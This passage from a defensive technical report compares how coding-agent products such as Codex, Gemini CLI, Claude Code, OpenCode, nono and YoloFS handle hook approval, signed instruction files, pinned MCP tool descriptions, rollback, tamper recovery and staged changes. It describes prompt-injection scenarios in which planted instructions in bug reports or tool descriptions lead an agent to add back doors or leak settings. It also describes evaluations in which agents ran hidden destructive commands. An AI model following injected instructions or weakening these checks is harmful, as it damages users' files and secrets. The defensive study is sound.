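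One contrary account, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026), states that changing a hook's program or script triggers a new review. OpenAI's documentation refers only to the hook's definition, and Vaughan describes no test, so this may be loose wording or a real change in the later version. Users can check by adding a comment to a harmless hook script, restarting Codex and seeing whether it asks for another review.

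Google's documentation names only two things that change the fingerprint, and the contents of a script are neither. Google's *Hooks on Gemini CLI* tells users to review scripts from untrusted sources themselves and suggests running untrusted hooks in a container. Taking the documentation at its word, the two products compare as follows:

| Change to a project hook | Codex 0.143.0 | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
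| The command runs a different script | Skips the hook until the user reviews it | Warns before running it |
| The matcher selects different tool calls | Skips the hook until the user reviews it | No warning documented |
| The script's contents change, but its path doesn't | Runs the hook | Runs the hook |

When a hook is a safety check, changing its matcher can turn it off without altering its command. For example, a hook that blocks passwords in edited files won't run on edits if its matcher no longer selects the editing tool.

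Skipping a changed hook can have a similar effect. This is cautious if the hook might be malicious, but if the hook enforces a safety rule, the agent continues without that rule. Aident's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running?* describes a report in which the desktop app silently skipped a hook in a trusted project until the user approved it through the command-line version. OpenAI says Codex prints a warning at startup when hooks need review. For a hook that enforces a safety rule, it would be better to hold the session until someone has reviewed the change.

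#### Bringing the script under the approval

A user can extend Codex's approval to a script by putting the script's hash in the hook's command. The command first runs `sha256sum -c` to compare the script with that hash, and starts the script only if they match. Since Codex hashes the command text, any new script hash requires a new approval:

hash of the definition → command text → hash of the script → contents of the script

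If the comparison fails before a tool call, the command should print a reason and exit with code 2. Codex and Gemini CLI both treat that code as a refusal. In Gemini CLI, most other error codes only produce a warning, and the tool call goes ahead. The script can still change in the milliseconds between the check and the interpreter opening it, and the check doesn't cover files that the script loads.

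Keeping the script where the agent can't write is simpler. Managed hooks in OpenAI's Codex work this way if the administrator sets the permissions correctly. The administrator defines the hooks centrally and uses their company's own software to install the scripts in a separate directory. Codex doesn't distribute the scripts, so the administrator's company is responsible for keeping them intact.

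### Signed instruction files

Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` need to be checked before the model reads them, because a later alert can't undo their influence on what the agent has already done.

nono does this with signatures. In version 0.47.0, nono scans the workspace before it starts the agent and looks for files that match the patterns in a trust policy. For each one, according to the source code of nono 0.63.0, it computes the SHA-256 hash, checks a list of blocked files, verifies the signature, and then checks that the policy trusts the publisher. Depending on the policy, a failure stops the session, produces a warning or only adds a log entry. nono also write-protects the files that pass, which prevents the agent from editing them during the session.

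The policy determines which files are protected this way. If it lists no patterns and the workspace has no signed bundle of files, the scan finds nothing to verify and lets the agent start. On macOS, version 0.47.0 can't check instruction files that appear after the scan, so it also checks whether any files named in the policy are missing from the workspace.

nono rejects trust on first use for the files themselves, which need a valid signature the first time nono encounters them. The policy is a different matter. A signature on it shows that nobody has altered it since signing, but no higher authority says who may write one. A comment in the 0.47.0 code compares the user's acceptance of the first policy to SSH's list of known servers. The user still has to trust something without proof, but it is one policy instead of every instruction file.

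agconf, a tool that copies a company's shared instructions into its projects, uses plain hashes. It manages a section of `AGENTS.md` along with rules, subagent definitions and skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. agconf's *File Integrity Checking* says that agconf writes each hash into the file it describes. A check recomputes the hash from the remaining text and compares the two. agconf runs this check before each commit, although the user can skip it, and again on a server when someone proposes a change.

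This works well for the accidents it mainly addresses, such as a developer editing a shared rule that the next update would overwrite. It gives little protection against a compromised agent, because anyone who can edit the text can also edit the hash beside it. The server check has the same weakness if it relies on the hash in the file. Comparing the file with the company's original copy would be much stronger, and agconf already has access to that copy when it restores a file. Plain hashes also cause some false alarms, such as when a program changes only the line endings.

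Skills often include scripts, which a signature on the instruction file alone would not cover. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes signatures that cover the entire skill directory, including scripts and reference files. Strict verification fails if someone adds an unsigned file. NVIDIA states that a signature doesn't prove a skill is safe, and recommends scanning and reviewing the skill before signing it.

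The user needs NVIDIA's certificate to verify a signature and, following the instructions, downloads it from NVIDIA's skills repository. This has the same weakness as getting a program and its hash from one server. It is safer to get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it for later checks.

### Pinned descriptions of external tools

Many agents connect to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. An MCP server sends the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines its inputs. The model chooses tools by reading these descriptions, so the descriptions can influence it just as instruction files do.

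Suppose a user approves a tool with the description "Search the project's issues". A month later, the tool's server adds a sentence to the description that tells the model to include the user's settings file with every search. The tool's name is the same, and file monitoring doesn't detect the new instruction because no file in the workspace has changed.

A harness can pin the description in three steps:

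1. At the first connection, show the user each tool's name, description and input schema, then store the text and its hash.
2. Hash the list again at every connection and whenever the server announces a change.
3. If a tool differs, withhold it from the model until the user has reviewed the difference.

The comparison in step 3 has to happen before the model reads the new description, because the model may otherwise follow it before the harness detects the change. The harness also needs a consistent format for hashing, because two lists with the same information in a different order would have different hashes. For this reason, sidekick sorts the fields of a hook definition before hashing it, and the same method works for tool descriptions.

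Pinning a tool's description fixes the text the model sees before calling the tool, but not what the server does. The operator of a remote server can change the program without changing the description, and the tool's results can contain injected instructions. If the server runs on the user's machine, the harness can also pin its program and startup settings. It must do this before starting the server, because the descriptions arrive only once the server is running.

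### Trusting a folder once or asking again

Coding agents differ in whether trusting a project folder is enough to let its hooks run. The simplest approach is to ask the user once to trust the whole folder. Mistral's Vibe Code CLI, for example, loads a project's hooks only if the user trusts the working directory. Codex requires trust in the folder and then a separate review of each hook. Datadog Security Labs found no such second review in Claude Code (version 2.1.185, according to its diagram). Claude Code's hooks menu shows each hook's command and source file, but users change hooks by editing the settings or asking Claude.

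One reason to ask only once is that people may start approving repeated prompts without reading them, which defeats the prompts' purpose. Even prompts limited to hooks, agent settings and instructions can become tiresome if agents edit those files themselves, as Wu's agents did with `AGENTS.md`. Developers who trust a project also run its tests and build scripts, which can do as much damage as a hook. Asking them separately about hooks may lead them to think that everything else is safe.

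Datadog Security Labs found that, in both Codex and Claude Code, other project settings could start code without further review once the user had trusted the folder. It advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials.

The case for asking again is that trust in a folder, like approval of `python3 scripts/report.py`, is tied to a name, even if the contents change. The user judged the project as it was on one day, and a colleague, a dependency or the agent may change it later. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which then ran whenever someone reopened the affected projects. A user who trusted a project before the package arrived couldn't have considered those hooks, but a review of new hooks would at least have given the user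 a chance to refuse them.

How well these approvals work depends largely on whether people read the prompts, and neither OpenAI's nor Google's hook documentation gives figures on how often they do. The number of prompts is easier to control. In the earlier false-alarm example, only 10 of the 400 changes affected hooks, workflows, editor tasks and agent instructions, and a developer can reasonably read 10 short diffs. To show them, the harness needs a copy of the approved text as well as its hash.

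The stronger policy is to ask again when a change affects something the harness runs or loads automatically, and to include the contents of any script involved. Ordinary source files don't need the same prompt, since a sandbox can limit what they do. The harness should ask the user directly and store the answer where the agent can't change it, or a compromised agent could approve its own hooks.

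## Restoring files after unwanted changes

A command that the user approved can still delete the wrong files, and restoring them requires an earlier copy. Agent products copy different files at different times, so an accident that is easy to reverse in one product may be permanent in another.

### Three ways to save earlier states

The simplest design saves a file just before the harness's editing tool changes it. Claude Code works this way and creates a new restore point at each user prompt. Anthropic offers the same feature in a library for building other agents, where three tools trigger a copy: `Write`, `Edit` and `NotebookEdit` (*Rewind file changes with checkpointing*). A restore puts the saved contents back and deletes any files that these tools created.

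With this design, editing two files in a project of 50,000 requires only two copies. But a shell command such as `rm` triggers no copy. As of September 2026, Anthropic also warns that a restore doesn't undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), although they use the same tools. It recommends git for undoing those edits.

The second design stores files the way git does. Git saves each version of a file as an object named after a hash of its contents, along with lists that show which object belongs at which path. A harness can keep these objects in a separate store, often called a shadow repository, so that saving snapshots doesn't affect the user's own commits and branches. Snapshots share the objects for unchanged files. If the agent changes 3 files in a project of 1,000, the next snapshot adds only 3 file objects and a few lists.

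OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses such a store. According to OpenCode's *Snapshots*, the agent takes a snapshot before each call to the model and another when the resulting step ends, then records which paths differ. An undo restores only those paths. Because OpenCode compares files on disk, it also detects changes made by shell commands. Docker's *Snapshots* describes a similar system for Docker Agent, Docker's program for running agents. Hermes Agent, from the AI developer Nous Research, keeps one shadow repository for all of a user's projects, according to the developer's *Checkpoints and /rollback*.

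The third design copies every file in the tracked directories, apart from exclusions. nono does this when it records its baseline at the start of a session. This design works without a git repository or support from the harness, but it has to read the whole tree for each snapshot. nono 0.47.0 hashes every file again, although a comment in its code describes a shortcut that skips files with the same size and modification time. Hashing every file is slower, but it detects changes even when a timestamp has been forged. When the session ends, nono 0.52.2 shows a summary of the changes and offers to restore the initial state.

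### How the products compare

The table shows the documented behaviour of six products. Docker Agent, Hermes Agent and nono take snapshots only if the user turns them on.

| Product and date | When it saves | What it covers | Restores shell changes? | Git-ignored files | Main limits | User's later edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Before an editing tool changes a file | Files its editing tools change | No | No rule documented | 100 restore points, about 30 days | No protection documented |
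| GitHub Copilot CLI, September 2026 | While it responds to each prompt | Files Copilot changes, in any directory | Unclear | No rule documented | 10 MB per file, 500 changed files per turn | Keeps them |
| OpenCode v2, October 2026 | Before and after each model step | The session's directory in a git repository | Yes | Leaves them out | 2 MiB per untracked file | Can overwrite them |
| Docker Agent, December 2026 | At the start and end of each turn | The working directory in a git repository | Yes | Leaves them out | 2 MiB per new file | No protection documented |
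| Hermes Agent, November 2026 | Before edits and certain shell commands | The project directory | Some | Has its own exclusion list | 10 MB per file, 50,000 files | Keeps them by default |
| nono, 0.47.0 to 0.64.1 | At session start, with later snapshots | All tracked directories, minus exclusions | Yes | Appears to include them | 300,000 entries, 2 GiB | Overwrites them |

A "Yes" for shell changes applies only to files that the snapshot covers.

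#### Protecting the user's own edits

In 2026, GitHub changed how Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, restores files. In June, GitHub described a git-based snapshot of the entire workspace. A restore checked out the recorded commit, removed newer files and reverted everything else, including the user's own edits and the effects of shell commands. On August 7, GitHub (2026) announced that `/rewind` worked without git and preserved later edits.

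The new design loses less of the user's work but may leave some of the agent's changes in place. GitHub said in September that Copilot CLI restores the files "Copilot changed", but didn't specify whether that includes changes made by shell commands. The same page still had a warning that a restore reverts the whole workspace, which matches the June design but contradicts the surrounding text. Users can check whether shell changes are undone by having the agent change a scratch file through the shell and then rewinding.

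Copilot CLI and Hermes Agent protect later edits by checking whether a file still has the contents the agent last wrote. If it does, the restore replaces the file; otherwise, it skips the file and reports it. Suppose an agent adds a back door to `auth.ts` and the user then corrects a spelling mistake in the same file. The contents no longer match, so the restore keeps both the correction and the back door. The check also can't distinguish a user's later edit from one by a hostile build script.

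Hermes Agent takes a snapshot before running shell commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `sed -i`, but its record of what the agent last wrote covers only two editing tools. If the agent changes `config.py` with `sed -i`, the default restore will therefore normally treat the change as the user's work and skip the file. Adding `--all` restores the file but also overwrites the user's edits.

OpenCode, by contrast, can undo changes the agent didn't make. If the user saves `notes.md` while a model step is running, the file differs between the two snapshots, and OpenCode attributes the change to the agent. A later undo can remove the user's notes. OpenCode advises committing or backing up important work before an undo and checking `git diff` afterwards.

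#### When there is no snapshot

Most of these products let the agent continue when they can't back up a file. OpenCode describes its snapshots as best effort, and the conversation continues if one fails. Hermes Agent doesn't block a tool call after a failed snapshot either. This avoids interruptions, but the user may not find out that a file wasn't backed up until they try to restore it.

Size limits can leave the biggest mistakes without a snapshot. If an agent reformats 501 files in one turn, Copilot CLI saves none of that turn's changes. According to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.0.116 from November 25 made `/rewind` report files it can't restore for this reason, which is useful but happens only after the damage.

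Nous Research says that Hermes Agent takes no snapshots when the agent's commands run in a container, so a user who adds a container for protection can't use snapshots to restore files. Hermes Agent also takes at most one snapshot per directory per turn, and running `npm test` doesn't trigger one. If a turn begins with `npm test` and the tests empty a directory before the first edit, the snapshot records an empty directory.

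If a project contains another git repository, Hermes Agent can't save that repository's files in a snapshot taken from the parent directory. It refuses a full restore from such a snapshot before changing anything, which is safer than reporting success for files it never saved. The user can still restore individual files outside the nested repository.

### How nono restores a snapshot

Restoring a whole tree involves deleting and overwriting files, so a faulty restore can do as much damage as the agent did. The code for nono 0.47.0 proceeds in six steps:

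1. Validate the paths. nono checks that every path in the manifest is inside a tracked directory and contains no `..`, which means "the directory above". Without this check, an altered manifest could make nono write to system files.
2. Scan the current files. nono hashes them, skipping excluded directories and applying the same limits on entries and size as for a snapshot.
3. Compare with the manifest. If a file's hash matches, nono leaves the file alone. If the hash differs or the file is missing, nono restores it.
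4. Rewrite the file. nono recreates missing parent directories, writes the stored contents to a temporary file and renames it into place, as it does for manifests.
5. Set the permissions. nono applies the recorded permissions but removes three special bits: setuid, setgid and sticky. The first two can make a program run with the rights of the file's owner or group.
6. Delete new files. nono removes every file that the scan found but the manifest doesn't list.

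Step 3 compares only contents, so a restore won't reverse a change that affects only a file's permissions. Someone has to correct the permissions separately.

Step 6 can delete the user's work. A `notes.md` that the user created during the session isn't in the baseline, so nono removes it. Nono can also remove an old file that it couldn't read when it took the snapshot but can read now, because that file counts as new.

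Several failures don't stop the restore:

| Problem | Response in nono 0.47.0 | State of the files afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest contains an invalid path | Error | Nothing has changed |
| The current files exceed a limit | Error | Nothing has changed |
| nono can't recreate a directory or restore a file's contents | Error | Some files may be restored, and new files are still there |
| nono can't set permissions | Warning only | The contents are right, but the permissions may be wrong |
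| nono can't delete a new file | Warning only | The new file is still there |
| nono can't read a file during the scan | No message | nono tries to replace the file if the manifest lists it, but leaves it in place if it is new |

The behavior in the second row can surprise someone recovering from an accident. Under the default limits, a log that grew to 3 GiB during the session would block the entire restore until the user moved the log elsewhere.

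nono restores each file atomically, but not the whole tree. The third row reflects this difference. If a restore fails on the 40th of 100 files, the first 39 are back in their old state but the rest are not, so the project may not compile. Running the restore again after fixing the cause is safe, because nono skips files that already match their old state.

Previewing a restore reduces the risk of losing wanted files. The library can list the changes a restore would make without making them, and `nono rollback show` in nono 0.55.0 displays a session's changes as a line-by-line diff. Neither preview includes warnings from the restore, so the user should compare the files with the snapshot afterwards.

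### One step with six effects

Suppose an agent works at the top level of a git repository and does six things in a single step. It edits `auth.ts` with its editing tool. It uses the shell to delete `helpers.ts`, write `dist/auth.js`, create a 5 MiB `debug.log`, change an existing git hook and send data to a server.

Git tracks both source files. The `dist` directory existed before the session and `.gitignore` lists it, but not the log. The user turned on rollback in nono and kept its default exclusions. The user now restores the state from before the step:

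| Effect | Claude Code, September 2026 | OpenCode v2, October 2026 | nono, 0.47.0 to 0.64.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool edits `auth.ts` | Restores the old version | Restores the old version | Restores the old version |
| A command deletes `helpers.ts` | File stays deleted | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A command writes `dist/auth.js` | Change remains | Change remains | Change remains |
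| A command creates `debug.log` | File remains | File remains | Deletes the file |
| A command changes `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Change remains | Change remains | Change remains |
| A command sends data to a server | Can't reverse it | Can't reverse it | Can't reverse it |

Claude Code reverses one of the six effects, OpenCode two and nono three. Which effects remain matters more than how many were reversed. If the user had committed `helpers.ts`, git can restore the committed version, and the next build will replace `dist/auth.js`. The log only takes up space, and it might be useful evidence after an attack.

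The hook is the most dangerous file left behind, and none of the three products restores it. OpenCode's snapshots leave out git metadata, and so do nono's by default. After the restore, the source code looks right, so the user may commit it, which runs the altered hook. The small separate baseline for `.git/hooks/` and `.git/config` described earlier would reveal the change, and keeping copies of those files as well as their hashes would let the user undo it.

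Small differences in the setup change the results. A `debug.log` of 1 MiB would be under OpenCode's limit, so OpenCode would delete it. If `dist` hadn't existed when the session started, the quick scan in nono 0.55.0 would not have excluded it, and accepting the offer to restore at the end of the session would remove the new build file. A user can test which rules apply by reproducing these effects in a test project, with a harmless hook and no real data.

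### Restoring the conversation and the files

A model's information about the project comes mostly from the conversation, which includes the user's prompts, the tool calls and the contents of files the agent has read. If a restore changes only the files or only the conversation, the conversation no longer matches the files.

Suppose an agent fixes `auth.ts`, the tests pass, and the user then restores only the files. The conversation still contains the edit and the successful tests, so the agent may describe the fix as finished when asked for release notes, or call a function that the restore removed when asked for another feature. If the user instead restores only the conversation, the fix is still in the file, but the agent has no record of making it and may take it for the user's work.

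Claude Code can restore the files, the conversation or both. Copilot CLI can restore the conversation alone or with the files. The `/undo` command restores both files and conversation in OpenCode, only files in Docker Agent and only the conversation in Hermes Agent. Someone who switches between these products could easily assume that a harmful file is gone when only the messages about it were removed.

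Hermes Agent's `/rollback` restores files and removes the latest turn of the conversation so that the two match. But if the user restores a snapshot from five turns ago, the documented behaviour would leave four turns describing work that is no longer in the files. After any partial restore, the user should tell the agent what has changed and have it reread the affected files before editing them.

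#### Injected instructions

After a prompt injection, an outdated conversation can cause the same damage again. Suppose the agent reads a bug report containing planted instructions while answering prompt 1. It does harmless work for prompt 2 and adds a back door to `auth.ts` during prompt 3. The user notices and has several ways to go back:

| Restore | The back door | The planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
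| Files only, to before prompt 3 | Gone | Still in the conversation |
| Files and conversation, to before prompt 3 | Gone | Still in the conversation, from prompt 1 |
| Files and conversation, to before prompt 1 | Gone | Out of the conversation, but still in the bug report |

The second option undoes everything in the turn that caused the damage, but it leaves the instructions in the conversation because they entered two prompts earlier, and the agent may follow them again. Even the third option fails if the user sends prompt 1 again and the agent reads the same bug report. Claude Code and Copilot CLI both put the old prompt back in the input box, which makes it easy to resend.

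Once the user has removed the planted request from wherever the agent found it, starting a new session is safer than summarizing the old one. Claude Code can compress earlier messages into a summary, but this does not remove the request. Anthropic says the original messages stay in the session transcript and Claude can still refer to them, and the summary itself might repeat the request. If the request was in `AGENTS.md` or another workspace file, the user also needs a snapshot from before it appeared there.

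### Recovering after suspected tampering

For an ordinary mistake (case 1), the product's own undo is often enough. Suspected tampering requires more care, because hostile code may still be running and may have changed files that no snapshot covers. A careful recovery has six steps.

1. Stop the agent and its child processes. Cancelling a reply doesn't necessarily end a program that an earlier command left in the background. If the agent runs in a container or virtual machine, the user can disconnect it from the network and stop the whole environment. On an ordinary machine, the user has to find and end the agent's processes, including any that have outlived the program that started them.
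2. Preserve the evidence. Before restoring anything, copy the workspace, the session transcript, the harness's logs and the snapshots to a place that the agent's account can't write to. The copy should include `.git`, ignored files and permissions.
3. Choose a snapshot from before the first suspect change. The change that raised the alarm may not be the first one.
4. Restore from outside the agent's reach. Use a trusted account or a clean machine, with a fresh copy of the restore program, and not an undo command inside the suspect session.
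5. Compare again. Hash the restored files, check them against a trusted baseline, and look for extra files and altered permissions.
6. Replace exposed credentials. Revoke every password, key and access token that the agent's account could read, and issue new ones.

#### Why the evidence comes before the restore

A restore can destroy evidence of what happened. As of September 2026, rewinding a Copilot CLI session removes all later messages and tool calls, along with the saved file changes for those turns. During a restore, nono deletes files that the baseline doesn't list, which might include a malicious script or its log.

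OpenCode keeps more history after an undo. The user can reverse the undo with `/redo` until they submit a new prompt. After that, the removed messages disappear from the active conversation but stay in the stored session history. This helps an investigation, but undoing a conversation doesn't erase a password that appeared in it. The evidence copy will contain the same secrets and needs suitable protection.

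The user should examine the copy with simple tools on a machine without valuable credentials. Opening it as a project in an editor or an agent could run the tasks and hooks under investigation.

#### Finding a clean snapshot

The best way to find the first suspect change is to compare successive snapshots, starting from a version that somebody reviewed. File modification times are weak evidence because they are easy to forge.

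In the earlier example, an agent altered a `Makefile` on Monday. If the user notices a strange network connection on Wednesday and restores Tuesday's or Wednesday's baseline, the restore will succeed and every hash will match, but the malicious build command will still be there. Only Monday's baseline or an older one is clean.

Restoring Monday's baseline also discards two days of legitimate work. The user can recover that work from the evidence copy by reviewing each difference and applying only the wanted ones. Copying whole files back would be quicker, but it could also restore the harmful changes.

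A clean snapshot may no longer exist by the time someone discovers an attack. Claude Code deletes a session's saved files about 30 days after it last saved one. By default, Hermes Agent keeps 20 snapshots per project and deletes the snapshots of projects it hasn't used for seven days. Someone who discovers an attack six weeks later therefore needs an ordinary backup or a commit from a remote git server. A remote commit is also better evidence than a local one if the agent could rewrite the local repository but had no permission to push.

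#### Restoring and checking

A new directory is usually the best place for the restored project. A fresh clone from a trusted server has no active git hooks and none of the old ignored files. The user can check local settings such as `.env` before adding them. nono's restore writes to the original paths and does not change excluded directories, so the user has to check or replace the old `.git`, `node_modules` and build directories.

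The snapshots also need to be trustworthy. By default, nono 0.64.1 stores them outside the project, in `~/.local/state/nono/rollbacks/`. Any other location the user chooses must be writable from the sandbox, so the agent may be able to access its own snapshots. In case 4, where the attacker could change the records, a successful restore and matching hashes prove little unless a copy or a root is stored elsewhere.

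The comparison in step 5 should extend beyond the workspace if the agent had access to other files. For example, if the user's shell configuration starts a malicious program at every login, that program can tamper with the project again after it is restored. If the agent ran without a sandbox and there is no baseline of the home directory, reinstalling the system or restoring a full backup may be the only way to be reasonably confident that the machine is clean.

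#### Replacing credentials

A clean comparison doesn't show which credentials an attacker copied. Logs may narrow the list, but if they don't cover everything the agent's commands did, it is safer to assume the attacker has every credential the agent's account could read.

The user can revoke the old credentials immediately from another device, which also limits further damage during the investigation. New credentials should go onto the machine only after step 5, since a surviving malicious program could read them too. The user should also check what was done with the old credentials while they were valid, such as pushing code, publishing packages or changing a database. Each of these changes needs to be repaired separately on the system where it happened.

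## Holding changes back until someone accepts them

Every rollback depends on a copy made before the damage. Staging instead keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files, which stay as they were until the user accepts the result. In the meantime, the agent's programs can read and build on those changes as usual.

### How an overlay works

The usual method is an overlay, which combines the original files with a separate layer that starts out empty. Writes go to the layer. Reads fall through to the originals unless the layer has its own version. Suppose an agent edits `auth.ts`, deletes `helpers.ts` and creates `debug.log`:

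| File | Original files | Separate layer | What the agent's programs find | After a commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `auth.ts` | Old version | New version | New version | New version |
| `helpers.ts` | Present | Deletion marker | No file | No file |
| `debug.log` | Absent | New file | New file | New file |
| `package.json` | Present | Nothing | The original | Unchanged |

Without the deletion marker, the next read would fall through to the original and `helpers.ts` would reappear.

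*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, an overlay for agents that try several solutions side by side. When a program first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into a layer. A commit applies any deletions and then copies the changed files out of the layer, while an abort discards the layer. Creating a layer took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the workspace had 100 files or 10,000, because BranchFS copies nothing in advance. Committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

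The main difference between staging and rollback is that if nobody notices an accident, staging leaves the original files in place, while rollback leaves the damage. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a tool that copies the workspace before a risky command, restores it if the command reports an error, and discards the copy if the command reports success. A cleanup script that deletes the wrong directory normally reports success, so the tool would discard the copy before anyone looked.

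A separate clone of the project also keeps the agent's edits away from the user's files. So does a git worktree, a second working directory attached to the same repository. Neither needs a special filesystem, and the user can review the result with ordinary git commands. But a new clone or worktree contains only committed files, so it lacks any uncommitted work and ignored files such as `.env`. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can still write outside the new directory. A worktree also shares the repository's hooks, so an agent that changes a hook changes it for the user too.

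*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) instead gives each agent a copy-on-write clone, which shares disk space with the original until one of them changes. The clone includes uncommitted work but skips large directories such as `.git` and `node_modules`. On a Mac, cloning 1,000 files (78 MB) took 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 125 milliseconds for `git worktree add`.

### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that covers the whole disk, not just the workspace, so it also holds back changes to git hooks and the user's shell configuration. In the earlier example with six effects, none of the three products restored the altered hook. Under YoloFS, the altered hook would have reached the real repository only if the user accepted the change.

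An ordinary overlay arranges its layer like the original directories, which makes renaming expensive. To rename a 3 GiB video, Linux's standard overlay, OverlayFS, copies all 3 GiB into the layer under the new name. YoloFS avoids the copy by storing contents separately from paths, in three structures:

- The file store holds the contents of new and changed files, each under a number.
- The override tree, kept in memory, records where each changed path gets its contents: from a numbered file in the store, from an original file, or from nowhere if the agent deleted it.
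- The journal, an append-only file on disk, records every change to the override tree.

Three operations show how these work together:

| Operation | Override tree afterwards | Contents copied |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `auth.ts` | `auth.ts` → stored file 1 | `auth.ts` |
| Delete `helpers.ts` | `helpers.ts` → nothing | None |
| Rename `demo.mp4` to `intro.mp4` | `intro.mp4` → the original `demo.mp4`; `demo.mp4` → nothing | None |

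When the agent finishes, a separate command-line program replays the journal and shows the user the net changes. The user can commit them, abort the session or leave them for later. A commit puts stored files in place, moves renamed originals and deletes the paths that lead nowhere. Since this replaces the originals, a user who accepts a harmful change by mistake still needs a backup to reverse it.

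#### Snapshots and movement between them

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. A snapshot consists only of a marker in the journal and a new generation number. YoloFS records the generation in which it created each stored file. If a program later writes to a file from an older generation, YoloFS creates a new stored file and keeps the old one.

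Each journal record also includes the path's previous source, so the command-line program can work out what a command changed by reading only that command's records, without replaying the whole session.

Zhong and colleagues call a return to an earlier state "travel". YoloFS rebuilds the override tree for that state and adds another marker to the journal, without erasing anything. Suppose an agent runs commands A and B, decides B was a mistake and travels back to the state after A. It then runs C, decides B was right after all, travels to the state after B and runs D. The final files contain the effects of A, B and D, but not C. The journal and store still hold the effects of C, evidence that some products' rewind commands delete.

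Ordinary overlays can also take snapshots by stacking layers, but a read may then have to search the whole stack. *TClone* (2026) found that the first read of an unchanged file slowed from about 1.3 to 5.7 milliseconds as the stack grew to 50 layers. YoloFS always has just one current tree to search.

Travel restores files but not the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that restoring only the files leaves the two inconsistent. For example, a test server that loaded the altered `auth.ts` may keep running the altered code until someone restarts the server.

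#### Access rules that the user refines

Staging can't reverse the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to paths. Each rule applies one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading and running files | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `write-ask` | Allowed | Asks the user |
| `read-only` | Allowed | Denied |
| `ask` | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| `deny` | Denied | Denied |

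A rule for a directory covers everything below it unless a more specific rule applies. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a program accesses their home directory. For example, if a build script tries to read an SSH key there, YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can decide about this one access or create a rule for later ones. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

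This gives the user better evidence than a prompt showing only `cargo build`, and the rule applies whichever command tries to read the key. The user also doesn't have to predict every file the task will need. Docker and Bubblewrap, two common sandboxing tools, fix the set of visible files at launch, so the user has to recreate the sandbox to expose others. YoloFS applies a new rule from the next access and records denials and rule changes in the journal for the final review.

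### How agents handled hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command also secretly deleted or overwrote files that the user would want to keep. The prompt asked for something ordinary, such as running a code checker or cleaning up build files. Each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

The damage was harder to spot in some tasks than in others. In three tasks, it was visible in a single script. Three others used a build file that called another script, two used longer chains, and the last three used compiled programs without source code. The agents received no warning to look for destructive changes.

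| Harness and model | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.45 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and YoloFS | Agent reversed the damage in 8, left it staged in 3 |
| The same without YoloFS | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Codex 0.101.0 with GPT-5.3-Codex | Asked to run the commands outside its sandbox |
| Copilot CLI 0.0.411 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
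| Gemini CLI 0.29.0 with Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |

Codex's prompts showed the command but not its hidden effects, so they gave the user little reason to refuse.

In the eight successes, the list of changed files didn't fit the request. When a compiled code checker deleted two files, the agent noted that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. In another task, a formatter rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent restored them, read the script and concluded that it wasn't a real formatter.

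The request seemed to explain the damage in the other three tasks:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original `src/` directory. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings for a live system. The agent judged the new contents safe and expected.
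- A program for checking configuration files reset two of them. The agent read both and took the changes for corrections.

YoloFS still held these changes back, so the user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether people would. Someone who knows that `.env` contained custom settings might spot the problem at once, while someone new to the project might make the same mistake as the agent.

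Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With 8 successes out of 11, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 43% to 90%.

#### A larger test with another model

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) expanded the task set to 102 dangerous tasks. They recreated the commands and change summaries that YoloFS gives an agent, and tested them in Claude Code 2.1.288 with a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Damage remained at the end of 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent reversed something, and 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. Overall, 35.3% of the final staged states contained damage. The full YoloFS would have kept that damage out of the real files unless a user accepted it.

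Wu and colleagues compared this with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy. Caper then gives a separate model (GPT-5.6 Luna) a short report of changed files, attempted connections and output to review. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the previous state and tells the agent why. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended with damage. It blocked 1.0% of 102 matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

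When Wu and colleagues removed the line-by-line differences from the report and left only the fact that a file had changed, damage rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came from overwritten files, because a list of changes shows that a file was deleted but not whether a rewrite is harmful. People reviewing staged changes probably need the line-by-line differences too.

### Routine tasks and overhead

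Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks to check whether holding changes back stops agents from working. Each task was a single operation, such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside, and some went through symbolic links. They used the same harness versions and models as in the first test.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Tool calls per task |
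|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
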